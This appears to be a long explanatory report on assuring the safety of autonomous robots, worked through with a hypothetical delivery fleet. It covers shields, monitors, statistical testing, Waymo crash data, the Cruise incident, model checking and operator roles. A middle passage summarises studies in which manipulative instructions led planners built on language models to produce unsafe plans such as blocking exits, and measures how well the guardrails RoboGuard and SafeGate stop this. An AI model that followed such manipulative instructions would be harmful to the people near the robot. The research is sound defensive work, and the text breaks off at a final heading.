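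The delivery company sets the threshold for collision risk at 1 in a million per crossing. On a quiet street, the computed risk after one "clear" report is 10.6 in a million, so the shield makes the robot wait. After two "clear" reports, the risk is 0.11 in a million, so the shield lets the robot cross.

A threshold for each action does not limit the total risk. Each robot makes 50 crossings a day, so the shield could permit a total risk of up to about 50 in a million per robot per day. The 2026 version ignores risk the robot has already taken, to keep the computation manageable. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) find in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that common shields which judge each action separately do not guarantee any limit on the total.

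They also prove that, in some situations, no shield can enforce a total limit without interfering with at least one controller that would have met it. In a deliberately extreme example, a robot reaches one of two junctions, each with probability one half, and each junction has a shortcut that always ends in a crash. The robot may crash on at most half its trips. A controller that takes only one of the shortcuts meets this limit, but one that takes both crashes every time. The shield observes only one junction per trip. If it permits both shortcuts, it does not enforce the limit, and if it blocks either of them, it overrules some controllers that would have met the limit.

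Designers therefore have to choose between risking a breach of the limit and restricting the robot more than necessary. An "optimistic" shield assumes that the controller would have acted as safely as possible in situations the shield did not observe, so the total risk can exceed the limit. A "pessimistic" shield assumes the worst and enforces the limit, but in Heck and colleagues' experiments it permitted only the same actions as a classical shield, which allows no avoidable risk.

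Heck and colleagues add that a shield makes decisions safe only within the assumed model. In low sun, the delivery robot's shield still treats the two looks as independent, so it computes a risk of 0.11 in a million when the true risk is 10.6 in a million, and it lets the robot cross. A stricter threshold would not help. The robot would take a third look into the same sun, which would lower the computed risk to about 0.001 in a million but leave the true risk unchanged.

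### Detecting a departure from the conditions of use

Preventing these crossings requires a measurement that does not depend on the faulty model. The company could fit a light sensor next to the camera and block the robot from starting to cross when the glare exceeds a set level, whatever risk the shield computes.

Suppose one in ten crossings on quiet streets would take place in low sun, and the sensor detects the glare in 95 per cent of these cases. Collisions from missed vehicles then fall from 1.16 to 0.17 per million crossings. The sensor can also detect sunlight reflected from a shop window, which a rule based on the sun's position would miss.

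The company can add similar monitors for its other conditions of use:

| Condition | What the monitor checks | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Approved street | Whether two independent position estimates agree | Wait on the pavement |
| Rain below 2.5 millimetres an hour | A rain sensor on the robot | Wait until the rain has stayed lighter for 10 minutes |
| Working radio link | A signal from the control room every second | Finish any crossing, then wait |
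| No emergency crew within 50 metres | Camera images of flashing lights | Wait and call an operator |

The last monitor is the weakest because it relies on the camera. A sensor can also fail without any obvious sign. A light sensor covered in mud, for example, will report darkness and permit every crossing. Hobbs and colleagues recommend checking that each component is still sending signals and that its readings are reasonable, which would catch a sensor that reports darkness at noon.

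*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers state the conditions under which each component's output is reliable. When those conditions no longer hold, the component should report "unknown" or "degraded" instead of passing on a doubtful result. The paper is a research agenda and does not test the proposal. In the talk published by Fisher and colleagues, Milford considers this kind of self-assessment mature in aerospace but at an early stage in robotics.

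People choose what to monitor, where to set each limit and how the robot responds. Even if every sensor works, the robot will respond only to departures that someone thought of.

### Safeguards for robots that follow spoken or written instructions

Some newer robots use a large language model to turn an instruction into a plan, such as a list of places to visit and objects to fetch. Limits on speed and distance still apply to the robot's movements, but they would not stop it from leaving a large parcel in front of a fire exit.

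Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, present a safeguard called RoboGuard. People first write general rules, such as not to harm anyone. A second language model, which does not receive the user's instruction, applies these rules to the robot's current map and writes formal constraints, such as a ban on entering the place where a person is standing. Conventional software then checks the robot's plan against the constraints and replaces the plan if it violates them.

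Ravichandran and colleagues tested seven kinds of harmful behaviour, including blocking an emergency exit and colliding with a person, in simulated indoor and outdoor settings. The unprotected planner produced unsafe plans in 92.3 per cent of cases under the most effective manipulative instructions. RoboGuard reduced this rate to 2.3 per cent and still allowed all the safe tasks. The rate rose to 5.2 per cent when attackers had full access to RoboGuard's internal state. On a real wheeled robot, RoboGuard prevented all 35 harmful behaviours.

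The software guarantees only that the final plan satisfies the constraints. The remaining failures occurred when the language model wrote unsuitable constraints, for example because it did not identify a hammer as a possible weapon. RoboGuard also needs an accurate map, so it cannot protect a person the robot's sensors have missed.

RoboGuard did much worse in tests reported by Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*. Their own safeguard, SafeGate, uses a language model to list a command's hazards and match them to a library of human-written precautions. It then applies fixed rules to authorise the command, reject it or ask a person for more information. Obi and colleagues compared SafeGate with RoboGuard, SELP (another rule-based safeguard) and two general language models on 230 written commands, of which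 100 were unsafe, 83 were safe and the rest were ambiguous. In the table, "blocked" includes asking a person for more information.

| System | Unsafe commands authorised, of 100 | Safe commands blocked, of 83 |
|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 0 | 6 |
| SELP | 26 | 12 |
| RoboGuard | 39 | 21 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 73 |

Obi and colleagues also ran 30 hazardous scenarios in a simulator, and RoboGuard authorised 28 of them. They explain that its prewritten rules failed when the danger came from missing information or from what would happen after the task. The general language models were safe on the written commands largely because they blocked so much.

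SafeGate has the best balance in this comparison, but its developers designed the test, and its true error rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent despite zero errors in 100 commands. SafeGate also asked for clarification on only 28 per cent of the ambiguous commands, compared with 91 per cent for GPT-4o. Obi and colleagues report only qualitative results for the part that monitors a real robot as it moves.

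### Fallback manoeuvres and the Cruise collision

All these methods need a safe fallback for when the robot's normal behaviour is unsafe. A delivery robot on a wide pavement can stop, but an aeroplane in flight cannot, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest that it could circle at a safe height. They also suggest that a spacecraft could enter a safe orbit.

Stopping is also dangerous for a delivery robot in the middle of the road. In the earlier calculation, a vehicle hits one in every 100 stalled robots. If the safeguards halt a robot mid-road once in 10,000 crossings, these halts alone cause 1 collision per million crossings, which is all the target allows. If the robot loses its radio link, it would be safer to finish the crossing, which takes at most 5 seconds on a dry road. But if a wheel jams, the robot may have to stop and call an operator.

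Designers must therefore choose a fallback for each situation, and the robot must identify the situation correctly. In October 2023, a car in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. Fortune (2024) reports that the Cruise car ran over her and stopped, but misclassified the accident as a side-impact collision. It then pulled over with the woman pinned underneath, dragging her 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

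Cruise programmed its car to either pull over or stay where it was after a collision. According to a recall filing that NHTSA published, a collision detection subsystem selected the response based on the other road users involved, the point of impact and the apparent severity. Pulling over after a minor collision can prevent a second one, but Cruise acknowledged in the filing that the car might also try to pull over after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground in its path.

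Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes. According to Carrier Management (2024), Exponent identified three errors that led the car to keep moving instead of making an emergency stop. The car failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of it had hit her, and was wrong about its own position. The fallback therefore relied on the car's perception, which was failing at the time.

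Cruise recalled the software, which NHTSA listed as affecting up to 950 units. *General Motors recalls all Cruise robotaxis after one dragged a pedestrian* (Los Angeles Times, 2023) reports Cruise's estimate that, without an update, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen every 10 million to 100 million miles. The delivery fleet travels about 438,000 miles a year, so it would take at least 23 years on average to encounter something that rare. Its designers therefore cannot rely on operating experience to reveal a bad fallback in time. They could require a robot to stay still after any possible contact with a person until an operator has checked the scene. This would sometimes leave a robot blocking traffic after it had only hit a bin, but moving could injure someone trapped underneath.

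### Needless stops and disabled safeguards

Stricter limits can add long delays for little extra safety. If the delivery company lowered the shield's threshold from 1 to 0.1 in a million, two "clear" reports would no longer be enough on quiet streets, where they leave a computed risk of 0.11 in a million. Every robot would look a third time, adding one minute per crossing. The fleet would wait about 30,000 more hours a year to prevent, by the shield's calculation, one collision every five years. The company could probably prevent more collisions by putting the money those hours would cost into better sensors.

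Monitors also cause false alarms. If the light sensor wrongly detects glare in 2 per cent of the 4,500 daily crossings in ordinary light, it causes 90 needless waits a day. Shop staff waiting for deliveries might then cover the sensor with tape, and operators might get used to overriding it.

One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up by Auto GCAS would probably make pilots turn the system off and lose its protection. The developers therefore ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, researchers decided that the system would count as free of nuisance if it acted only when less than 1.5 seconds remained before it would be too late to recover.

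The acceptable balance between false alarms and missed detections depends on the consequences of each. Hobbs and colleagues note that people tolerate false alarms from lift doors, since they can usually take the stairs, but a door that fails to detect a person is dangerous. In a fighter aircraft, an unnecessary manoeuvre can disrupt the mission. Pilots can switch Auto GCAS off or, for low flying, choose a mode with smaller safety margins. Having the off switch made them trust the system more.

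An off switch is harder to justify for the delivery robots, because an operator who overrides the light sensor mainly endangers drivers and passers-by, while a pilot who disables Auto GCAS risks their own life. The company could let operators report false alarms and request a different limit without letting them send a robot across the road while the sensor indicates glare.

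## Checking that the robot meets its target

A shield can keep the computed risk of every crossing below 1 in a million while the true risk is ten times higher. So the company also needs evidence of how often its robots actually collide. It can let them cross streets and count the collisions, calculate the rate from a model, or combine the two.

### Counting crossings without a collision

Suppose the fleet makes n crossings without a collision. If every crossing has the same probability p of ending in one, and crossings are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians reject any value of p that would give the record less than a 5 per cent chance. The highest value they cannot reject satisfies

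(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If n trials produce no failures, they support the claim, at 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3/n. To show at this confidence level that it meets a target of at most one collision per million crossings, the fleet needs about 3 million crossings without a collision. At 5,000 crossings a day, this takes about 600 days.

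A single collision makes the test longer. If m is the expected number of collisions in the test, the chance of one or none is e⁻ᵐ × (1 + m), which falls to 5 per cent when m is 4.74. The company therefore needs about 4.7 million crossings, or 950 days, if one collision occurs, and 6.3 million crossings if two occur.

The 95 per cent figure means that a fleet with a collision rate at or above the target would produce such a clean record at most 5 per cent of the time. It does not mean that the fleet has a 95 per cent chance of meeting its target. Fleets that are safer than the target requires can also fail the test. A fleet with half the permitted rate has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 3 million crossings without a collision, and one with a tenth of the permitted rate has a 74 per cent chance.

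The company should fix the length of the test in advance. If it plans for 3 million crossings but extends the test to 4.7 million after a collision, a fleet exactly at the target has a 7.6 per cent chance of passing instead of 5 per cent. Further extensions raise this chance.

The rule also assumes that p stays the same. If the manager keeps the robots off east-west streets during the test and sends them there afterwards, the 600 days do not count as evidence about those streets.

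The rarer a harm has to be, the longer it takes to confirm that the robots meet the target. The company decided to tolerate one serious injury in 25 years, and confirming that rate would take 75 years without one. Showing that the robots have fewer collisions than human couriers is quicker. The couriers in the earlier example have 4 collisions per million crossings, so 750,000 crossings without a collision, or 150 days, would be enough.

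Developers can also count events that are more frequent than collisions. One in ten crossings in front of an undetected vehicle ends in a collision, so the company could count these crossings instead and try to show that they number fewer than 10 per million. This would take only 60 days without such a crossing. But the method works only if the one-in-ten figure is right, and it does not cover collisions with other causes, such as stalled motors.

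In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*. Road crashes in the United States then killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95 per cent confidence, that their rate was no higher. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. They concluded that developers could not establish safety by test driving alone.

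### Waymo's 271 million miles

Commercial fleets are now much larger than the one Kalra and Paddock imagined. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It publishes the number of crashes over that distance and compares this with the number it would expect from human drivers. The counts in the first three rows below are calculated from its published percentages and differences.

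| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | About 58 | About 3 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | About 1,024 | About 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | About 437 | About 80 | 82% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclist injured | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Rear-end crash with an injury | 169 | 88 | 48% |

The figures for human drivers come from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the same areas, excluding motorways. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since crash rates differ between districts. It counts every crash in which its car hit something or was hit, whoever was at fault. People do not report an estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without this correction, the reduction in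 injury crashes would still be about 74 per cent.

Chance cannot plausibly explain the difference in serious crashes. Three crashes are compatible with a long-run average of up to about nine over the same distance, which is still far below 58. However, Waymo marks a case as "unknown" if it has not obtained the police report in time, so the count may rise.

The data do not show whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. At the death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, about three deaths would be expected in 271 million miles, so even zero deaths would barely be statistically significant. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to compare fatal crashes separately.

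In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, read the descriptions of 736 crashes of highly automated vehicles from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They judged that 64 crashes of Waymo's driverless cars, over about 50 million miles, would have been reported. That is 68 per cent fewer per mile than human drivers had in the same areas, with a 95 per cent interval of 60 to 75 per cent.

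Their method depends on subjective judgement, but they counted doubtful cases against Waymo. Chance also affects the smaller numbers more. Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3 per cent higher than that of human drivers, but this is based on two crashes. For collisions with cyclists, the estimate was 19 per cent above the human rate, with an interval from 62 per cent below that rate to well over three times it. Waymo's larger data set now shows a clear reduction in crashes that injure cyclists.

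Both comparisons use the average human driver, who is sometimes drunk, tired or distracted. Teoh and colleagues accept this as a useful baseline but point out that a vehicle that crashes less often than people do is not necessarily safe. Waymo says that nobody knows how many miles alert, sober drivers cover, so it cannot calculate a crash rate for them. The delivery company would have the same difficulty comparing its robots only with careful couriers.

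Another criticism is that many of the cars are empty. In the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody inside. Of those 31 crashes, 25 caused only property damage, compared with 18 of the 33 involving occupied cars. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to everyone involved, and that airbag deployments, which do not depend on whether anyone is in its car, have fallen as much as injury crashes. This is a good reply to the claim that empty cars explain most of the reduction.

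Empty miles matter more when measuring the safety of a journey. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports from California regulators' data that nearly half of Waymo's miles there carry no passenger. If a taxi drives two miles for every mile with a passenger, an 82 per cent reduction per mile is still a reduction of about 64 per cent per passenger mile, compared with a private car that never drives empty.

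The results also apply only to the places and conditions in the data. Waymo's comparison includes no appreciable snow and does not adjust for time of day. Teoh and colleagues warn that their result may not hold in new cities or for other companies. They could not calculate rates for Waymo's competitors, because only Waymo published its mileage in usable form. IIHS president David Harkey calls the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" in the institute's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

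### Calculating the risk with a model checker

A company that has not yet driven its vehicles needs another source of evidence. One option is probabilistic model checking, in which a program calculates how likely a model is to meet a stated requirement. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) traces the technique to the 1980s, when researchers wanted to verify computer programs that make random choices. Engineers have since used it on airbags, pacemakers, spacecraft and robots. In the airbag work, they checked two designs against safety standards and identified the exact causes of the violations.

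The user supplies a model and a query. For the delivery robot, the query could be

P=? [ F collision ]

where F means "at some point in the future" and P=? asks for the probability. The user can also ask a yes-or-no question, such as whether this probability is at most 1 in a million.

The simplest kind of model is a Markov chain, a set of states with a fixed probability for each move between them. This chain describes one crossing of a quiet street in ordinary light. If either of the robot's two looks raises an alarm, it waits at the kerb until the traffic has changed, then starts again.

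| From | To | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Kerb | Vehicle coming | 0.01 |
| Kerb | Street empty | 0.99 |
| Vehicle coming | Crossing in front of it, because both looks missed it | 0.0001 |
| Vehicle coming | Kerb, after an alarm | 0.9999 |
| Street empty | Safely across | 0.9025 |
| Street empty | Kerb, after a false alarm | 0.0975 |
| Crossing in front of a vehicle | Collision | 0.1 |
| Crossing in front of a vehicle | Safely across | 0.9 |

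Let x be the probability that a robot now at the kerb eventually has a collision on this crossing. It can collide on this attempt, or return to the kerb and face the same probability x again:

x = 0.01 × (0.0001 × 0.1 + 0.9999x) + 0.99 × 0.0975x

Solving this gives x = 0.112 in a million, the same figure Bayes' rule gave earlier. A model checker such as PRISM or Storm builds and solves such equations automatically. According to Kwiatkowska and colleagues, researchers have analysed Bluetooth protocol models with more than 10 billion states.

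The result covers every possible sequence of events in the model, including a robot that returns to the kerb 50 times. A simulation of the same chain would produce about one collision in every 9 million runs, and would need more than 800 million runs to estimate the rate to within 20 per cent. But the result is exact only for this model, which does not account for low sun.

A query can also include the robot's choices. Morse, Araiza-Illan and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Specification and Analysis of Autonomous Systems under Partial Compliance*, modelled a home robot that assists a person with memory loss. The person wanders at random on a grid of 49 squares, and the robot has to reach them in time without exceeding a speed limit or running out of battery. Morse and colleagues considered six speed limits and ten time limits. For a given combination of limits, PRISM calculated the probability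 that a robot always making the best possible choice would succeed from each starting position, and reported the lowest. Each calculation took less than a minute on an ordinary computer.

A designer can use such results to find the lowest speed limit at which the robot still succeeds often enough. The results do not show how a particular robot will perform, because its software may choose worse actions than the model checker did. Morse and colleagues also removed from the model any action that would immediately cause a collision with the person. Their figures therefore measure how well the robot could do its job if something else prevented such collisions.

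### Three misses in 300 tests

The inputs to a model are usually estimates. The developers measured the detector's 1 per cent miss rate on 1,000 recordings. Suppose only 300 of those came from quiet streets, and the detector missed 3 vehicles in them. The best estimate for quiet streets is still 1 per cent, but the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.2 to 2.9 per cent.

The model checker uses 1 per cent as if it were an exact value. The table shows the result for the upper end of the interval, 2.89 per cent before rounding.

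| Miss rate | 1 per cent | 2.89 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions per million crossings in ordinary light | 0.11 | 0.93 |
| Collisions per million crossings in low sun | 10.6 | 30.7 |
| Share of crossings permitted in low sun | 8.4 per cent | 0.2 per cent |
| Crossings permitted in low sun per day | 420 | 11 |

The miss rate has nearly tripled, but the risk in ordinary light is more than eight times higher, because both looks have to fail and the model therefore squares the miss rate. At the lower end of the interval, the risk would be about 0.005 in a million. Three misses in 300 tests are therefore compatible with risks that differ almost 200-fold.

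More tests narrow the range. If the detector missed 30 vehicles in 3,000 recordings from quiet streets, the upper end would be about 1.4 per cent, and the robot could make about 5 per cent of its crossings in low sun. Testing on these recordings takes much less effort than 600 days on the street. Some model checkers can also take a range for each uncertain input and calculate a range of risks. That range accounts only for the limited number of recordings, not for errors in the model.

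### Combining earlier evidence with field data

When the fleet starts work, the company has the model's result and a growing number of crossings. Bayesian methods combine them. The company first expresses what it believes about the collision rate before the robots start, which statisticians call the prior, and then updates it with what happens. Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots*, use a standard formula that, adapted to crossings, reads

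new estimate = (t₀ × λ₀ + n) / (t₀ + t)

Here λ₀ is the earlier estimate of the collision rate, t₀ is the weight given to that estimate, measured in crossings, and n is the number of collisions in the t crossings since.

Suppose the developers' calculations and tests suggest a rate of 0.5 collisions per million crossings, and the company trusts this as much as data from 2 million crossings. After 1 million crossings without a collision, the new estimate is 1 collision in 3 million crossings, or 0.33 per million. The same method gives a 95 per cent probability that the true rate is below the target. The company reaches this point after 200 days instead of 600 because it counted its earlier evidence as 2 million crossings.

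That saving is justified only if the earlier evidence is sound. If the developers overlooked low sun, and one crossing in ten happens in low sun, the true rate is 1.16 collisions per million crossings. A fleet with that rate has a 31 per cent chance of completing 1 million crossings without a collision, so the company could easily approve robots that miss the target. The chance of completing 3 million without a collision is only 3 per cent.

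Zhao and colleagues use ranges to reduce the dependence on any one guess. Suppose experts put the earlier estimate between 0.5 and 2 collisions per million crossings, and give it as much weight as 0.5 million to 2 million observed crossings. After 1 million collision-free crossings, the new estimate lies between 0.17 and 1.33 per million, so the company cannot yet tell whether the robot meets its target. The whole range is at or below the target only after 2 million collision-free crossings, which take 400 days.

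Events that have never happened need different treatment because, with no observations to correct the prior, the estimate depends heavily on it. For these events, Zhao and colleagues ask experts for only a few bounds, such as an 88 per cent probability that the event's rate is below one value and a 10 per cent probability that it lies between that value and another ten times higher. Infinitely many priors fit these bounds, so the method calculates the lowest and highest estimates that any of them could produce after a given time without the event.

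Zhao and colleagues demonstrated the approach on a simulated underwater robot that inspects the chains anchoring floating wind turbines and cleans them with a water jet. An attempt at cleaning can succeed, fail harmlessly or cause catastrophic damage to the robot or the chain. They required the probability of mission failure to be at most 5 per cent and the expected energy use not to exceed the energy left in the battery. The robot was to clean as many of the six chains as possible within those limits.

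Before each attempt, the robot updated its estimates and ran a model checker on the possible plans for the remaining chains. When it first tried to clean the third chain, all eight plans met the requirements, and it chose the one that cleaned the most chains. The attempt failed, which used up energy and lowered the robot's estimate of how reliably it could clean that chain. Only seven plans then met the requirements, and only five did after a second failure. The third attempt succeeded. By the time the robot reached the last chain, it had cleaned three and skipped one, and one had not needed cleaning.

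This shows that a robot can check its own plans against a limit that people set and drop a plan when new evidence indicates it would break that limit. We can't conclude that the robot would stay within the 5 per cent limit at sea, because Zhao and colleagues chose the priors themselves and describe only one simulated mission in detail. Their proofs guarantee the calculated ranges only if the experts' bounds are correct. The number of plans doubles with each additional chain, so a much longer mission would need a faster method.

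### Using simulation, proof and trials together

Luckcuck and colleagues (2021) explain in *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use* that formal methods, such as mathematical proof and model checking, can cover every case but often need a simplified model. Physical tests use the real robot in real surroundings but can cover only a few cases. Simulation falls between the two in realism and coverage. The paper recommends using all three on the same robot so that the results of each method can be checked against the others.

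The delivery developers could divide the work as follows:

- They prove that the control software never starts a crossing without two "clear" reports.
- They simulate thousands of crossings with different traffic, weather and sun positions to look for situations in which the detector fails.
- They drive a remotely controlled dummy car past a robot on a closed road, to measure how well the detector and brakes work.
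- They send a few robots onto public streets with an attendant and count the vehicles that the detector missed.

Disagreement between the methods can reveal a wrong assumption in the model. If missed vehicles cause 0.11 collisions per million crossings, as the model predicts, the chance of three or more such collisions in 3 million crossings is about 0.5 per cent. If that many occur, the developers should look for a wrong assumption, such as that errors in low sun are independent, before attributing the collisions to chance.

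Even a crude simulation can be useful. Luckcuck and colleagues cite a study of one robot in which 32 of the 33 software faults that appeared in field tests also appeared in a simple simulation. However, the researchers already knew which faults to look for, and unknown faults are harder to find. Verification tools can also be wrong. For example, if a simulator misrepresents friction, the simulated robot might always stop on wet leaves, which would give the developers false confidence in the kerb brake.

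In September 2024, six British regulatory and assurance bodies, responsible for areas including nuclear sites, railways and aviation, discussed autonomous inspection robots at a workshop in Manchester. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) reports that the participants also expected this mixture of simulation, physical tests and real-world trials, with trials in restricted surroundings before wider use. They wanted developers to state their assumptions about the robot and its environment, and to cover fallback behaviour as well as normal operation. For the delivery fleet, those assumptions would include the one-in-ten chance of a collision in front of an undetected vehicle, which affects every risk calculated so far.

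Developers do not have the resources to examine every component equally closely. Luckcuck and colleagues advise them to rank components by their importance to safety and use the strongest methods on the most important ones. For example, developers should use a proof to check the software that brakes at the kerb, but ordinary testing is enough for the screen that shows the customer a greeting.

### What an update does to the evidence

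Evidence from 3 million crossings applies to the version of the software that made them. If the developers retrain the detector to cope with low sun, the new version may miss fewer vehicles in glare but more in rain. If the detector is a neural network, they cannot tell by reading the changes which situations the retraining has affected.

Frequent updates make it impossible to confirm the target by counting crossings. If the company releases new software every month, each version makes about 150,000 crossings. Even with no collisions, that number supports only a claim that the rate is below 20 per million, which is 20 times the target. Waymo pools the miles from all its software versions because smaller groups would make its comparison less conclusive. The pooled figures show how the service has performed so far, and newer versions count for more because Waymo now drives many more miles.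 But a recent version could be worse than its predecessors without this being visible in the pooled figures. Waymo therefore evaluates each new version separately before release.

Luckcuck and colleagues recommend that developers assess every change to hardware or software against the original design and verification results, for both the changed component and the whole robot. They also advise against robots that keep learning after deployment unless this is absolutely necessary, because such a robot changes continually and nobody checks each change before it takes effect. Participants at the Manchester workshop raised the related problem of people using robots for new tasks beyond their original safety limits. For example, a delivery robot that starts carrying hot soup may need new tests even if its software has not changed.

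Some evidence is still useful after an update. The proof for the kerb brake remains valid as long as the brakes, the backup and the switch stay the same. The developers can also run the new detector on all the existing recordings overnight, enter the new miss rates in the model and repeat the calculation within minutes. They should collect fresh recordings too, because a detector that they have repeatedly adjusted to the same 1,000 may do better on those than on the street.

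The old crossings may still be evidence that the new version is safe. If the company counts 3 million clean crossings with the previous version as 1 million with the new one, it needs another 2 million, or 400 days, to reach 95 per cent confidence. The size of this reduction is a judgement, and someone should justify it by explaining what changed. It could be small for a new battery monitor and should be almost total for a new detector. In either case, the company can install the update on five robots first, so that a serious fault affects 250 crossings a day instead of 5,000.

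### Is a probability enough?

Some engineers want more than a low estimated failure rate before a robot works near people. Luckcuck and colleagues recommend keeping users and operators away from a robot in a hazardous workplace until its developers have shown that it cannot harm them "under any circumstance, including failures". They also want to be able to verify that software making high-level decisions will always choose correctly, and would use opaque machine learning only where necessary.

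The 3/n rule supports their caution. Aviation regulators permit a catastrophic failure condition about once in a billion flight hours. Testing this directly would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or 1,000 years for a thousand aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year. Engineers therefore have to calculate a rate this low, and one wrong assumption, such as that two sensors fail independently, can make the result wrong by a factor of a hundred. This is a good reason to add requirements that do not depend on the estimate, like the aviation rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe.

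Others doubt that developers can get anything better than a probability in an uncertain environment. Morse and colleagues depart from methods that require a robot to meet all its requirements "always and forever". They argue that demanding full compliance may leave the robot with little chance of success, so they let the designer choose an acceptable probability instead. Nobody can prove where a confused person will walk next, so if the home robot had to be certain of reaching them in time, it could never be approved. Zhao and colleagues likewise give a range for the probability of failure.

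The two sides disagree less about particular parts of a robot. Developers can prove that the delivery robot's software never starts a crossing without two "clear" reports, but not that the street is clear, because that depends on sunlight, dirt and drivers. Luckcuck and colleagues accept that statistical analysis is useful where absolute guarantees are impossible, and want monitors to check the robot's assumptions while it works. A proof about a physical machine also holds only under its assumptions, as the kerb brake's failure on wet leaves shows.

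A ban on any possible harm is realistic for a robot that is fenced off or too weak and slow to hurt anybody, but on public streets it would rule out delivery robots and cars. The company should therefore prove what it can about the software's decisions and use measured probabilities for the rest. It should not skip a feasible proof because the estimated risk is low. For instance, if the developers could prove that the robot always stops when its camera fails, they should do so rather than rely on a calculation that camera failures are rare.

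## What managers and operators decide

Developers can verify a robot for certain streets and weather, but managers at the delivery company decide which districts to serve, how many operators to employ, how to train them and which incidents require taking the robots off the street. During a shift, operators start the robots, help those that can't determine what to do, watch the rest and stop any that behave incorrectly.

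### Developers, commanders and operators

Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* summarises three articles by Lena Trabucco on who makes which decisions during the design, deployment and use of autonomous weapons. Developers choose the training data, the machine learning method and what the operator's screen shows. Commanders decide whether to use the weapon and set limits on its area, targets and time. They also oversee training, maintenance and software updates. Operators guide the weapon by authorising adjustments, observe it, and end an attack that might break the law or go beyond the mission.

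Trabucco argues that operators may in some ways have the least control of the three groups, although public debate tends to treat their power to approve or abort an attack as the essence of human control. The weapon may act faster than they can follow, and long uneventful watches weaken their attention. They may also accept the machine's suggestions too readily, especially if the screen does not show how uncertain those suggestions are. A commander who keeps the weapon out of a town can therefore achieve more than an operator who has seconds to notice that it is heading there. Trabucco still considers operators essential, because they can respond to what the weapon is doing at that moment.

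This argument about roles is not a measurement, and how well it fits the delivery fleet depends on when a robot asks for help. An operator can do little for a robot that is already in the road, because it is there for only 5 seconds. But a robot at the kerb can wait for an answer, so an operator who tells it to stay there has complete control over that crossing.

Managers need information from developers to make their own decisions well. Trabucco thinks commanders must know how a system is likely to fail in particular conditions, but do not need to write code, just as they do not need to understand the physics of a bullet. The delivery manager likewise has to know that the detector fails in low sun, but not how it works.

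### Which crossings to refer to an operator

Reviewing every crossing for 30 seconds would take about 42 hours of work a day. If the robots refer only the most uncertain 2 per cent, the operators review 100 crossings in 50 minutes. The company has to choose the level of uncertainty at which a robot refers a crossing to an operator, and this threshold affects both the wage bill and the number of collisions.

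Suppose all crossings are on quiet streets and one in ten takes place in low sun. The company lets the robot refer some crossings to an operator when its light sensor detects glare, instead of always making it wait. The threshold for referral has to use the light sensor, because the robot's risk calculation does not account for glare. The operator also needs a different view of the street, perhaps from a fixed camera that does not face the sun, because the robot's camera would show the same glare.

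The table shows the collisions caused by missed vehicles when operators notice 90 per cent of the vehicles the robots missed, and when they notice half. The figures are for robots that refer crossings in glare first.

| Share of crossings referred | Operators' time per day | Collisions per million crossings, 90 per cent noticed | Collisions per million crossings, 50 per cent noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
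| None | None | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 2 per cent | 50 minutes | 0.97 | 1.06 |
| 5 per cent | 2 hours 5 minutes | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| 10 per cent (all those in glare) | 4 hours 10 minutes | 0.21 | 0.63 |
| All | 41 hours 40 minutes | 0.12 | 0.58 |

The developers set a limit of 0.6 collisions per million crossings due to missed vehicles. Operators who notice 90 per cent of missed vehicles can meet this limit by reviewing about 6 per cent of crossings. Operators who notice only half would have to review about two thirds of crossings. With attentive operators, reviewing all crossings instead of 10 per cent would add more than 37 hours of work a day and prevent about one collision every six years.

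A manager who saves on staff by having the robots refer fewer crossings therefore also raises the collision rate, even if nobody discusses collisions when deciding on staffing. Daily totals don't show the busiest times. If all 500 crossings in glare fall within two hours, they would need more than two operators working constantly. A single operator would have about 14 seconds for each crossing instead of 30, and would probably notice fewer vehicles.

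### When to withdraw the robots

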